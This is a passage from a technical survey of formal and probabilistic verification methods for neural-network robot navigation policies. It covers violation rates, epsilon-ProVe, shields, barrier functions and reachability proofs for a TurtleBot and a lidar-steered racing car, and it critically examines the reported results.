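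Corsi's more basic reason is that training improves a policy in small numerical steps and typically ends at an approximation of the best policy, so even a perfectly chosen penalty would not bring violations to exactly zero. The thesis therefore uses training for preferences that the robot may occasionally violate, and verification afterwards to select policies that meet the strict requirements. This selection can leave very few policies when training does not account for those requirements, as in the TurtleBot results, where only two of 260 PPO policies passed.

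### Would the robot ever meet these situations?

The test may be too strict for these results to matter in practice, since 99.7 per cent of policies fail it although all of them reach the target at least 96 per cent of the time. The queries let each lidar reading vary independently of its neighbours, whereas the walls and furniture of real rooms produce a small and quite regular subset of those combinations. A policy that mishandles one combination among billions fails the query, as does one that drives at every obstacle, and the solver's search is not weighted towards combinations that a real room would produce.

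The objection is strong, and the TurtleBot study does not fully resolve it. Amir and colleagues did not measure how often their policies encounter violating inputs, and they started the physical trials from situations that the solver had found.

Other experiments suggest that violations are at least connected to ordinary failures. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that collisions rose sharply near a policy's own violating inputs, both for navigation policies trained with PPO and for those trained with TD3, a different algorithm. With TD3, collisions rose from 1 or 2 per cent to between 12 and 34 per cent. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared several training methods for mapless navigation, and the method with the fewest verified violations also had fewer collisions. Neither result measures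 how often violating inputs occur in operation, but both would be surprising if such inputs were unrelated to the situations robots encounter.

The acceptable fault rate also depends on how long the robot runs. At one decision per second, a robot makes 28,800 decisions in an eight-hour day. A fault that affects one decision in 100,000 would occur about once every three and a half days, and a fleet of a hundred robots would have almost thirty a day. Loops are worse than these counts reflect, because a robot that enters one stays there until its surroundings change or someone moves it.

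The objection is strongest against using SAT and UNSAT answers to rank policies. An UNSAT answer is useful even if the situations it rules out are strange, and the two policies that passed are better candidates as a result. But the other 778 all count as failures, whether they have a single unusual violation or fail over half the region. Choosing among them requires an estimate of how much of the region is unsafe.

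## Measuring how much of the input space is unsafe, and guarding it during operation

A solver returns SAT whether a policy fails on one input or on most of the inputs in the query. In the worked example of a verification query, the three-input network's output satisfies y ≤ −1 at a single point, while it satisfies y < 0 wherever 3x₂ + x₃ < x₁, a region that fills 1/18 of the cube of permitted inputs. The solver returns SAT for both queries.

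### The violation rate

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, measure the unsafe share of the region, which they call the violation rate. For a query with precondition P and postcondition Q, it is

violation rate = (volume of inputs satisfying both P and Q) / (volume of inputs satisfying P)

In the three-input example, the rate is 0 for y ≤ −1, about 0.7 per cent for y ≤ −0.5 and about 5.6 per cent for y < 0. A rate of zero does not imply UNSAT, because a single violating point has no volume.

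Marzari and colleagues count points on a grid instead of measuring volume. In their example, two inputs each run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The network violates its property at 8,951 of them, or 87.7 per cent.

The violation rate could help an engineer choose among the 778 TurtleBot policies that failed verification, but the comparison is fair only if every policy is evaluated under the same precondition P, because adding harmless inputs to P lowers the rate without making any policy safer.

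### Why exact counting is hard

An ordinary verifier can be used to compute the rate by repeatedly splitting the input space. For each box of inputs, the algorithm runs one query to check whether any input violates the property and another to check whether any input satisfies it. The box is safe if no input violates the property and unsafe if none satisfies it. Otherwise, the algorithm halves the box and repeats both queries on each half. Finally, it adds up the unsafe boxes.

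Each of these queries is an NP-complete problem, and there can be many of them. Dividing each of the TurtleBot's nine inputs into ten intervals gives a billion boxes. The algorithm can leave large boxes whole if they are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, but it must keep splitting boxes along the border between safe and unsafe inputs. In the three-input example, that border is a slanted plane that no finite number of boxes can fit exactly, so the splitting ends only because the grid has a smallest step.

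Marzari and colleagues proved that counting a network's violating inputs is #P-complete, so researchers don't expect to find a fast algorithm for it. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions that are each easy to check, such as counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula. Katz and colleagues had proved ordinary verification NP-complete by turning a formula into a network that has a violating input exactly when the formula has a solution. In that construction, each solution corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violating inputs also counts the solutions.

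Even estimating the number of violations is hard if the error must be proportional to the true number. An algorithm that always came within a factor of ten would return zero exactly when there are no violations, so it would also solve the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any exist.

Bounding the absolute error is much easier. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 26,500 random inputs are enough to estimate any violation rate to within one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network or on how many inputs it has. A sample of this size can therefore distinguish a policy that fails on 5 per cent of the region from one that fails on 30 per cent, but it can't distinguish a failure rate of 0.001 per cent from zero.

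Sampling is fast enough to use during training. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, used it to train a simulated TurtleBot3 with 11 laser readings. When the robot enters a state covered by a safety property, the algorithm samples inputs from the property's region, runs the policy on them and lowers the reward by the fraction that violate the property. This can penalize unsafe choices before the robot hits anything. After each collision, the algorithm also adds a property that forbids the same action in a small region around that state. The resulting policies had fewer collisions than policies trained with ordinary collision penalties, and formal verification found lower violation rates. The method gives no guarantee about the final policy.

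### Locating safe and unsafe regions with ε-ProVe

A single percentage doesn't tell an engineer which situations are dangerous. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, address this with an algorithm called ε-ProVe, which combines splitting with sampling. It first reduces the property to one number that is negative exactly when the policy violates it. For the TurtleBot's collision queries, this could be the higher of the two turning scores minus the score for "forward". The algorithm then works through the region box by box:

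1. It draws n random inputs from the box and computes the number for each.
2. If none of the results is negative, it labels the box safe.
3. If all of them are negative, it labels the box unsafe.
4. If the results are mixed, it splits the box and repeats the procedure on the parts, down to a minimum side length ε.

Mixed boxes that have reached the minimum size don't count as safe.

The guarantee for a safe label follows from a short calculation. Suppose less than a share R of a box is safe. Each random input is then safe with a probability below R, and all n are safe with a probability below Rⁿ. If the algorithm finds no violation among n inputs, it can therefore state with confidence

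α = 1 − Rⁿ

that at least a share R of the box is safe. For R = 0.99 and α = 0.999, it needs 688 inputs per box.

This confidence applies to one box, and a region may contain thousands. With 10,000 boxes and a 0.1 per cent chance of error in each, up to ten wrong labels would be unsurprising. Lowering the chance of error takes relatively few extra inputs, because n grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks. With 1,833 inputs per box, the chance of error falls to one in 100 million, and the chance of any wrong label among 10,000 boxes is at most 0.01 per cent.

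Even with higher confidence, a box correctly labelled safe may be up to 1 per cent unsafe when R = 0.99, and nothing prevents a robot from entering that part. The older tool ProVe, which *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses, avoids this by calculating guaranteed limits on the network's output across the whole box. If the limits are too loose to show whether the property holds, it splits the box further. ε-ProVe is faster because it skips this calculation, but it doesn't prove that every point in its safe boxes is safe.

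### Why the violation rate is not a probability of collision

Marzari and colleagues point out that the violation rate can also be read as the probability of violating the property. This is correct if inputs arise uniformly at random from the region, but a robot's inputs depend on the rooms it moves through and are not uniformly distributed.

Suppose the TurtleBot faces one long, straight wall. The wall's distance and angle determine all seven lidar readings, so the readings from all such scenes form a two-dimensional surface, which has no volume in the seven-dimensional input space. A policy that clearly violates the property on this surface also violates it nearby, but the layer of nearby violations can be extremely thin. In principle, a policy could drive at every straight wall and still have a violation rate close to zero. Open space causes a similar problem because a beam that meets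 nothing reads exactly 1.00 m. Some of the robot's most common inputs therefore lie on the outer faces of the region, which also have no volume.

The rate can also be misleadingly high, if most of the violating inputs come from scenes that the robot never meets.

To estimate the probability of a collision, an engineer would need to know how often the robot's observations during operation violate the property, and how often a violation leads to a collision. The violation rate measures neither. Two studies from May 2026 come closer to measuring the first by restricting the inputs they sample.

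### Violation rates for policies with memory

A recurrent policy's action depends on the current observation and on the policy's internal values, called the hidden state. Fixing the observation and sampling hidden states at random is a simple way to estimate the policy's violation rate, but most hidden states could never result from a real sequence of observations and actions.

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) presents RNN-ProVe, a method that filters out combinations of situation and hidden state that cannot occur. RNN-ProVe records which hidden states occur in each situation during training, then uses these records to train a second network as a classifier of which hidden states can occur. It samples hidden states at random, keeps those the classifier accepts, and computes the share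 of them for which the policy chooses an unsafe action.

The researchers tested it on navigation in grids where obstacles fill about a fifth of the cells. The agent sees only the cells next to it and must travel from one corner to the opposite one. They trained ten policies for each grid size and drew a million hidden states per estimate:

| Grid | Unfiltered sampling | RNN-ProVe | Stated error, in percentage points | Slower volume calculation |
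|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 23.9% | 1.4% | 1.0 | 1.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 21.2% | 13.4% | 1.05 | 13.0% |
| 16 × 16 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 2.6 | No result in 45 minutes |

Unfiltered sampling overstates the rate in every grid, by a factor of almost 17 in the smallest. The slower calculation uses the same classifier and agrees closely with RNN-ProVe on the grids where it finishes. For the 4 × 4 grid, the researchers replaced the classifier with an exact list of possible hidden states, and the result was still 1.4 per cent. RNN-ProVe took about 0.03 seconds or less per estimate, while the slower calculation took almost four minutes for the smallest grid and over 17 minutes for the next.

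The result for the largest grid is much less certain. The estimate is 0.8 per cent, with a stated error of 2.6 points at 99 per cent confidence, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.4 per cent. The stated error may also be too small. The proof adds the classifier's error rate, 1.64 per cent for this grid, directly to the error in the violation rate, but the classifier accepts only about one sample in eight. If it mislabelled 1.64 per cent of all the samples, the mistakes could make up as much as 13 per cent of those it accepted. In the two smaller grids, the classifier is accurate enough for this to make little difference.

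The filter removes hidden states that can't occur, but it doesn't weight the others by how often they occur, so the resulting percentage is not the probability of a collision in normal operation. RNN-ProVe also works only with discrete states and observations, so engineers can't yet apply it directly to a recurrent policy that takes continuous lidar readings.

### Bounding a TurtleBot's actions under sensor error

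The other study, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, examines only states that the robot reached in test runs. Its method, VIA, has a training stage and a verification stage.

In training, the simulated TurtleBot3 incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends within 0.5 m of an obstacle. Many training methods limit the average cost per run, which allows a few very bad runs if the others are good. VIA instead limits the average cost over the worst tenth of runs, called the conditional value at risk.

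In the verification stage, VIA assumes that each policy input may be wrong by up to 0.01. It tracks these errors through the network using a polynomial plus an interval that covers whatever the polynomial misses. This produces a reachable set, which here consists of guaranteed ranges for the robot's speed and turning rate. VIA takes the lowest, middle and highest value of each, simulates the nine combinations until the next decision, and counts the state as safe if none leads to a collision. The safety rate is the share of visited states counted as safe.

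The researchers compared seven training methods, each with five random seeds. Four of them show why the measures can disagree:

| Training method | Runs with a collision | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, no safety constraint | 15.0% | Not reported | 98.4% |
| RCPO, penalises average cost | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| CVaR-CPO, limits the worst runs | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

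RCPO has the lowest average cost but not the highest safety rate, so the researchers conclude that average cost alone is not enough to measure safety. The conclusion is sensible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The average costs of RCPO and VIA differ by only 0.35, and each has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the order could easily change with other seeds. The safety rates differ by 1.7 points, which is larger than the variation between seeds but still small.

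The safety rate is also an imperfect guide to how often a policy collides. TD3 scores higher than RCPO although it collides almost four times as often. One reason is that the rate averages over states, and most states in a run are harmless even if the run ends in a crash. The reported verification times, 2.5 seconds per state and 3.8 minutes per run, imply about 90 states per run, so a safety rate of 99.1 per cent means almost one failed state per run on average. In 500 trials with a Clearpath Jackal, a larger wheeled robot, the VIA policy's collision rate rose from 1.7 per cent in simulation to 8 per cent, while its safety rate stayed practically the same, at 99.2 per cent.

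The nine combinations are only a sample, so the collision test isn't a proof, and the researchers call it a sampled robustness test. It also needs a map of the obstacles, although the policy doesn't. The test looks only one decision ahead, whereas reachability analysis of whole trajectories follows the robot over many decisions.

VIA's own policies receive a cost budget as an additional input. This budget changes at every step in training, but the verification fixes it at its starting value. If the budget also changes in operation, the calculated range may not contain the robot's action.

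### Switching a shield on only in unsafe regions

A shield checks each action the policy chooses during operation and replaces any that are unsafe. This makes a faulty policy usable, but the check takes time at every step. Corsi and colleagues measured this delay in Particle World, using the five policies that had passed testing but failed verification. The shield eliminated the policies' rare collisions but made the computation 31 to 40 times slower, even though it changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions.

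Their remedy, verification-guided shielding, is to find out in advance where the policy needs no supervision:

1. ε-ProVe divides the input space into boxes that are probably safe and boxes that are unsafe.
2. Marabou checks each box labelled safe. If it finds a counterexample, the box moves to the unsafe list.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe boxes into fewer, larger ones. In Particle World there were about 60,000 on average, too many to search quickly at every step.
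4. During operation, the shield runs only if the current input lies in one of the merged boxes.

Merging may include some safe inputs, but this only wastes time by making the shield run more often than necessary. The researchers also tried to simplify the list of boxes with logical formulas, but searching the formulas was slightly slower than searching the boxes.

They tested the method on five mapless navigation policies as well:

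| Policy (random seed) | Slowdown with the shield always on | Share of steps with the guided shield on | Slowdown with the guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 4.8× | 61.7% | 3.6× |
| 225 | 4.4× | 53.1% | 3.5× |
| 239 | 4.5× | 2.1% | 1.8× |
| 243 | 4.5× | 1.3% | 1.6× |
| 310 | 4.6× | 3.4% | 1.5× |

The benefit depends strongly on the policy. Policies 104 and 225 still need the shield for more than half their steps. For the other three, the shield is almost always off, so most of the remaining slowdown probably comes from checking whether the input lies in an unsafe box. The absolute slowdowns are a poor guide to those on a real robot, because the researchers loaded each shield with 1,000 formulas. A robot with fewer rules would lose less time.

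However, the researchers skipped step 2, the exact check, for mapless navigation. The shield is therefore off in boxes that only sampling has labelled safe, and some of these may contain violating inputs. In Particle World, where the researchers did run Marabou, it took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy, compared with four to eight minutes for ε-ProVe. The navigation experiment shows that the method can save time on a robot's policy, but it doesn't include a proof. Running step 2 would provide one for constraints M1 to M5.

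### Correcting actions with a barrier function

Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, also start from regions found by ε-ProVe, but they adjust the robot's speed and turning rate continuously. They use a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's position that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe set. In its simplest form, the controller must keep

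dh/dt ≥ −k · h

for some positive constant k. The robot may approach the edge, but the closer it gets, the more slowly h may fall. If h starts at h₀, it can never drop below h₀ · e^(−kt), which is always positive, so the robot never reaches the edge.

In this system, h is the squared distance to a detected obstacle minus the square of a safe distance. At each step, an optimiser looks for the smallest change to the policy's two velocities that satisfies the inequality. If the policy's action already satisfies it, the change is zero.

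Barrier function theory proves that the robot stays in the safe set if the inequality always holds and the model of its motion is correct. The guarantee is weaker for this robot because ε-ProVe searches only around states where the policy acted unsafely in training, and its labels are probabilistic. The regions it finds are also sets of sensor readings and other policy inputs, whereas h depends on positions, and the step from those inputs to positions has not been proved correct.

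The printed formulas raise further doubts. For a TurtleBot3 that turns around its centre, the stated equations of motion give

dh/dt = 2 (p − p_obs) · (cos θ, sin θ) v

where p is the robot's position, p_obs the obstacle's, θ the heading and v the forward speed. The turning rate is absent because turning on the spot doesn't move the robot. The optimiser's printed constraint nevertheless includes a term for the turning rate. If the software uses that constraint, the optimiser could satisfy it by turning the robot while the distance to the obstacle keeps shrinking just as fast. The printed safe distance also grows as the robot moves away from an unsafe area, which is probably a misprint.

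The evidence that the layer works is therefore mainly experimental. Marzari and colleagues added it to policies trained with three different methods and observed no collisions in 100 simulated trajectories. They then tested three policies on a real TurtleBot3. Without the layer, the robot reached its target in 72.7 per cent of runs and collided in 24.9 per cent. With the layer, it reached the target in every run without colliding.

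These results are good, but the samples are small. As in the Particle World tests, 100 runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 3 per cent. The real-world figures are averages over ten trajectories. If that means ten in total, a robot with the original collision rate would have about a 6 per cent chance of completing all of them safely. If it means ten for each of the three policies, the results are very unlikely to be due to luck.

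The layer also seems to free robots that get stuck. Some of the regions where the robot barely moved contained no visible obstacle, and robots using the layer reached their targets more often. The researchers add that the layer doesn't improve the policy's ability to navigate, so a freed robot can reach its target only if the policy can guide it there from its new position.

### Shields that always have a safe action available

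A shield fails if it rejects the policy's action and has nothing to replace it with, which can easily happen when several rules apply at once. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) check before deployment that a set of rules is realizable, meaning that for every observation and every stored history, at least one action satisfies all the rules. The check doesn't involve the policy's network, so the result holds for any policy.

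One such shield was built for a mapless robot with 23 lidar beams about 15 degrees apart. The robot first turns and then moves forward or backward. The shield's collision rules forbid a turn if any lidar reading is below a threshold calculated from the robot's shape, and limit forward movement according to every obstacle the beams detect in the robot's path.

The shield also has a rule against loops. It stores the robot's recent positions, headings and actions, sorts them into cells, and forbids the robot from repeating an action it recently took in the same cell. This rule makes realizability difficult because standing still, which would usually satisfy the collision rules, is no longer something the robot can keep doing.

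Because the loop rule refers to the past, an automatic check of it might never finish. Kim and colleagues proved that they can rewrite such a rule so that the check always finishes, provided the robot's current position and action fully determine its next position.

They also counted how many of 500 test runs left the shield without a permitted action:

| Steps stored | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
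|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

The setting with 100 stored steps and 30 action cells never failed in testing, but the check showed that it isn't realizable. This is probably because a robot that stays in one position cell for 30 steps could use up all 30 action cells while the shield still remembers every one. Test runs rarely or never reach this situation. For the navigation experiments, the researchers chose a setting that had passed the check, apparently the one with 13 stored steps and 30 action cells.

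They ran each policy 500 times. The following table gives the percentage of runs that reached the target, followed by the percentage with a collision:

| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both, with the closest safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| Moderate B | 85 / 4 | 85 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Expert A without lidar | 22 / 78 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 1 | 69 / 1 |

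The policy without lidar is the most informative case. The collision rules prevented all its crashes, but 60 per cent of its runs then ended in a timeout, often with the robot moving back and forth. The loop rule helped somewhat, and choosing the safe action closest to the one the policy had chosen helped much more. The better policies' success rates rose by only a few percentage points, about as much as they vary between seeds.

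Realizability guarantees that an action satisfying the written rules always exists. The robot may still fail to reach its target, because a loop longer than the stored history remains possible. The rules may also not cover every collision. The remaining 1 per cent of collisions involved obstacles that the lidar didn't detect, and the researchers suggest adding more beams. The shield can't yet be used in real time because finding a replacement action can take too long.

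## Proving whole trajectories free of collisions when the verifier has a map

To prove that a robot released in a particular room will keep driving without hitting a wall, the verifier has to calculate what the robot will measure after each step forward. The verifier can't calculate these measurements from earlier readings alone, because those readings don't show which way the surfaces face. One-step queries and shields don't provide such a proof, since a query checks how the policy reacts to an obstacle the robot already detects, and a shield corrects one action at a time.

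If the engineer gives the verifier a map with the position of every wall, the verifier can calculate every lidar reading from the robot's position and heading. The policy stays mapless because it still receives only its usual inputs, and only the verifier's model includes the walls. This model is a closed loop in which the position determines the readings, the readings determine the action, and the action determines the next position.

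### Cutting a room into regions where readings are linear

Suppose a wall lies along the line x = 2, with coordinates in metres, and one of the robot's beams points 30 degrees away from the x-axis. From position (x, y), the beam's reading is

r = (2 − x) / cos 30° ≈ 2.31 − 1.15x

This is a linear function of position, so a solver can use it directly. If the wall ends at the corner (2, 1), the formula holds only while the beam hits the wall below the corner:

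y + (2 − x) · tan 30° ≤ 1

Above the corner, the beam continues to whatever lies behind. If that is a parallel wall at x = 3, the reading suddenly grows by 1.15 m. The border between the two cases is a straight line from the corner back along the beam.

Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, draw such a line from every corner and for every beam, until it meets an obstacle. Together with the obstacles' edges, these lines cut the workspace into regions. Within one region, each beam hits the same edge wherever the robot stands, so all the readings are linear functions of position. The number of regions depends on the number of corners and beams:

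| Corners | Beams | Regions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 111 | 0.02 s |
| 8 | 38 | 1,851 | 0.3 s |
| 12 | 8 | 137 | 0.03 s |
| 12 | 38 | 2,418 | 0.5 s |
| 12 | 120 | 23,347 | 8 s |
| 12 | 298 | 142,487 | 87 s |

The number of regions grows roughly with the square of the number of beams in the results Sun and colleagues report, although they describe the growth as exponential. When the number of beams rises from 38 to 298, a factor of 7.8, the number of regions rises by a factor of 59. Geometry also limits the growth to roughly the square, because n straight lines cut a plane into at most about n²/2 pieces. This stage is therefore manageable even for a lidar with hundreds of beams.

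### Working backwards from the obstacles

The regions turn an infinite set of positions into a finite graph. Sun and colleagues then look for safe starting points:

1. For each pair of regions, a solver checks whether the policy can take the robot from one to the other in a single step. The query combines the borders of both regions, the linear formulas for the readings, the network and the robot's equation of motion, which must also be linear.
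2. The algorithm marks every region that touches an obstacle or the edge of the workspace as unsafe.
3. It marks every region from which the robot can move into an unsafe one, and repeats this until it finds no more.
4. Any region still unmarked is a safe place to start.

If the robot's state includes speed as well as position, the algorithm also divides the speeds into small intervals. The search checks whether a finite system can reach an unwanted state, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as a common part of model checking.

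The result holds for any number of steps. A robot in an unmarked region can move only to another unmarked region, so it never reaches an obstacle.

The method can also reject safe starting points. Suppose one point in region A leads to region B, and a different point in B leads into a wall. The algorithm marks both regions as unsafe, even if no robot starting in A reaches the dangerous part of B. Even for a policy that never crashes, the proven safe area could in principle be small or empty.

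The definition of safety leaves two smaller gaps. It treats the robot as a point, and it considers the robot's position only at the end of each step, so the robot could cut across a corner during a step. For straight movements, an engineer could close both gaps by enlarging the obstacles by the robot's radius plus half the length of a step. The lidar formulas would still have to use the original walls.

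### The cost of checking the network in every region

With 142,487 regions, there are about 20 billion ordered pairs to check. Sun and colleagues reduce the number of checks by first testing whether the robot can get from each region to larger areas made up of many regions. If the robot can't reach a larger area, it can't reach any region inside it.

They also analyse the network once for each starting region, to find which combinations of active and inactive ReLUs can occur there. In one region, only 11 of the 4.3 billion combinations for a 32-neuron network could occur. With this preparation, most of the reported transition checks took seconds and the slowest took just over three minutes, whereas most ran past the one-hour limit without it.

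The preparation itself can take hours, and deeper networks are much harder to prepare than shallow ones:

| Hidden layers | Neurons in the largest network with that depth | Time to prepare one region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 2.4 hours |
| 2 | 182 | 3.5 hours |
| 3 | 62 | 3.5 hours |

For a network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons, preparing a region took about two minutes on average across eight regions. At that rate, preparing the 2,418 regions of the 38-beam workspace on one processor would take three and a half days, and 142,487 regions would take almost seven months. The true times may be shorter, because smaller regions tend to have fewer possible combinations.

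The experiments time the stages separately and don't report a finished safe set for any workspace. The figure of 298 beams therefore applies to the geometry, not to a complete proof that the robot avoids collisions.

### Why the heading has to stay fixed

The formulas are linear only if each beam keeps its direction in the room. In the example above, turning the robot by an angle θ changes the denominator from cos 30° to cos(30° + θ), so the reading no longer depends linearly on the robot's state. Sun and colleagues therefore assume a fixed heading. This assumption suits a quadcopter that can fly sideways without turning, but not most wheeled robots.

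The TurtleBot that Amir and colleagues verified nearly meets the requirement. It turns by exactly 30 degrees and its beams are 30 degrees apart, so from a known starting heading its beams can point in only twelve directions. One set of regions for these twelve directions would serve all twelve headings, and each forward step would move the robot a fixed 5 cm. If the number of regions grows with the square of the number of beams, a workspace with twelve corners would have about 300 regions, or about 3,700 combinations of region and heading.

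The policy's other two inputs, the distance and angle to the target, are not linear functions of position, so the verifier would have to use upper and lower limits for them in each region, which would produce more false alarms. Turning errors would also move the beams away from the twelve directions. Neither team tried this combination, but the TurtleBot's network is small enough to make it a reasonable experiment.

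### A racing car that steers by lidar

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) dropped the fixed heading and verified a one-tenth-scale racing car that drives through a hallway and around a 90-degree right turn. The car's network receives only lidar readings and, ten times a second, outputs a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way. The constant throttle gives a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

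Each wall has its own formula for the readings. If the car is at perpendicular distance d from the wall, and a beam makes an angle β with the perpendicular, the reading is

r = d / cos β

Up to four walls can be in view near the turn. The verifier compares the beam's direction with the directions of the two corners to decide which wall the beam hits, and therefore which formula applies.

Dividing by a cosine makes some beam readings very sensitive to the car's heading. Suppose the car is 75 cm from a wall. A beam at 60 degrees to the perpendicular reads 1.50 m, and turning the car by one degree raises this to 1.55 m. A beam at 80 degrees reads 4.32 m, and the same turn raises it to 4.79 m, an increase ten times as large.

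The verifier calculates reachable sets because it can't divide the space of positions and headings into regions with exact linear formulas. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that computing exactly which states a system with a neural network can reach is usually intractable. The verifier therefore computes a somewhat larger set that certainly contains them all, and uses it as the starting set for the next step.

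For the car, each round begins with a set of possible positions, headings and speeds. The verifier calculates the possible lidar readings, then the possible steering angles, and then the possible states a tenth of a second later. Seventy rounds cover seven seconds, enough for the car to take the turn and reach roughly the middle of the next hallway. If no set comes within 30 cm of a wall, a car starting in any state in the first set is safe for those seven seconds.

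Each round makes the set slightly too large, and the excess accumulates. Ivanov and colleagues therefore divided the 20 cm starting range into 40 slices of 0.5 cm and verified each slice separately. When this failed, they tried slices of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm.

### The limit of about 40 beams

If some positions in a set send a beam to one wall and other positions send it to another, the verifier has to follow both cases separately. More beams produce more such splits, and the number of paths can grow exponentially. Ivanov and colleagues tested networks trained with two algorithms for continuous actions, DDPG and its successor TD3, on the verifier Verisig:

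| Beams | Neurons in each of two hidden layers | Networks verified | Average time per slice | Share of time spent on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 64 | 5 of 6 | 1.1 to 2.4 hours | 8 to 12% |
| 21 | 128 | 5 of 6 | 3.8 to 6.4 hours | 17 to 20% |
| 41 | 64 | 1 of 1, except for two slices | 3.3 hours | 5% |
| 41 | 128 | 0 of 1 | – | – |
| 61 | 64 or 128 | 0 of 2 | – | – |

The car's lidar has 1,081 beams, so even 41 is less than 4 per cent of a full scan. The 41-beam result also leaves 4 mm of the starting range unproven, because the researchers stopped two of its 100 slices after 24 hours without an answer.

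Ivanov and colleagues report that the network took roughly 10 per cent of the verification time, or nearly 20 per cent for the larger networks. The car's motion and the lidar formulas took the rest. The preprint, *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019), identifies the lidar formulas as the harder of the two, but neither version gives separate times for them. For this car, even a tool that verified the network instantly would save at most a fifth of the time. Faster network verifiers help much more with the TurtleBot queries, where the network is almost the whole problem.

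An unfinished verification is not strong evidence against a network. In the preprint, Verisig did not finish on any of the three DDPG networks with 128 neurons per layer, but the published version reports proofs for two of them. The networks are presumably the same in both versions, because their real-car results are.

### Crashes on the real car

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the one in the model. Each of the twelve 21-beam networks made ten runs of seven seconds with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten more with them uncovered. The following table adds up the runs without a crash:

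| Networks | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Six trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Six trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| All twelve | 109 of 120 | 72 of 120 |

When a laser beam hits a reflective surface at an unfavourable angle, too little light returns to the lidar for it to detect the surface. The network then receives a reading of open space where there is a wall. This happened occasionally even with the surfaces covered, and the researchers believe it caused the crashes in those runs. The formulas were otherwise fairly accurate. With the car standing still, more than 90 per cent of the readings unaffected by reflections were within 5 cm of the calculated value.

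The proofs assume that every beam returns the distance to the nearest wall, so the crashes don't contradict them. But the crashes do show how much the guarantees depend on that assumption. Some networks with a complete proof crashed in most of their runs, and one crashed in all ten runs with the surfaces uncovered.

In the hallway with covered surfaces, the ten networks that Verisig verified completed 90 of 100 runs safely, and the two it couldn't verify completed 19 of 20. Two networks are too few for a firm comparison, but these runs provide no evidence that the verified networks were safer. They therefore don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when the surfaces are covered.

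Slice thickness may be more informative than the verdict. If a network needs thin slices, its outputs change a lot when its inputs change slightly, so it might also perform poorly with faulty readings. With the surfaces uncovered, the networks verified in 0.5 cm slices completed 52 of 70 runs safely, and those that needed thinner slices completed 12 of 30. However, six of the seven networks in the better group were trained with TD3, so the training algorithm could explain the difference.

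The faults are easy to imitate in simulation. When the researchers removed five random beams near the turn, the four networks they tested stayed safe in 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent of runs. On the real car with the surfaces uncovered, the same networks had completed 0, 4, 9 and 9 safe runs out of ten. But the team couldn't train a network that tolerated the faults, so they had no robust network to verify. Including the faults in a proof would also take a lot of computation, since there are 20,349 ways to choose five missing beams out of 21.

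### Joining proofs together for longer tracks

A seven-second proof doesn't cover the next turn, and extending the calculation makes the sets grow until they touch a wall. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by dividing the track into segments of five types: a straight hallway, left and right turns of 90 degrees, and left and right turns of 120 degrees, all 1.5 m wide.

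For each type of segment, the researchers prove that a car entering in a certain range of states passes through safely and leaves in another range. They choose the ranges so that a car leaving any segment is always within the entry range of the next, whatever its type. Together, the proofs show that the car can safely complete any finite track built from the five types. Straight segments can have any length above a minimum, because the researchers show that the car keeps returning to a small set of states.

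The car has separate steering networks for the two kinds of turn, and other networks that classify the current segment from the 21 lidar readings. Those classifications are sometimes wrong, for instance when a turn is still too far away for the lidar to detect. The proof covers the steering and classification networks together, including when the classification is wrong.

The researchers' algorithm computed a narrow entry range in which the car must be between 75 and 83 cm from the left wall, heading between about 0.24 degrees to one side and 0.11 degrees to the other, and moving at exactly 2.4 metres per second. The researchers enlarged these limits slightly for the proof. A real car that leaves a turn half a degree off course would probably still be outside them, and the proof would then not apply. The study includes no runs on a real car.

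The computation was also much larger than for a single turn. At full speed, the car moves 24 cm between decisions, so it may be up to that far into a new segment before it can react. Allowing for this raised the number of separate calculations per turn from 20 to 1,000. Each calculation took 6 to 12 hours on average, depending on the turn. The four turns together took about 36,500 hours of processor time, or 19 days on the researchers' 80-core machine if every core was always busy. The networks accounted for only about 5 per cent of that time.

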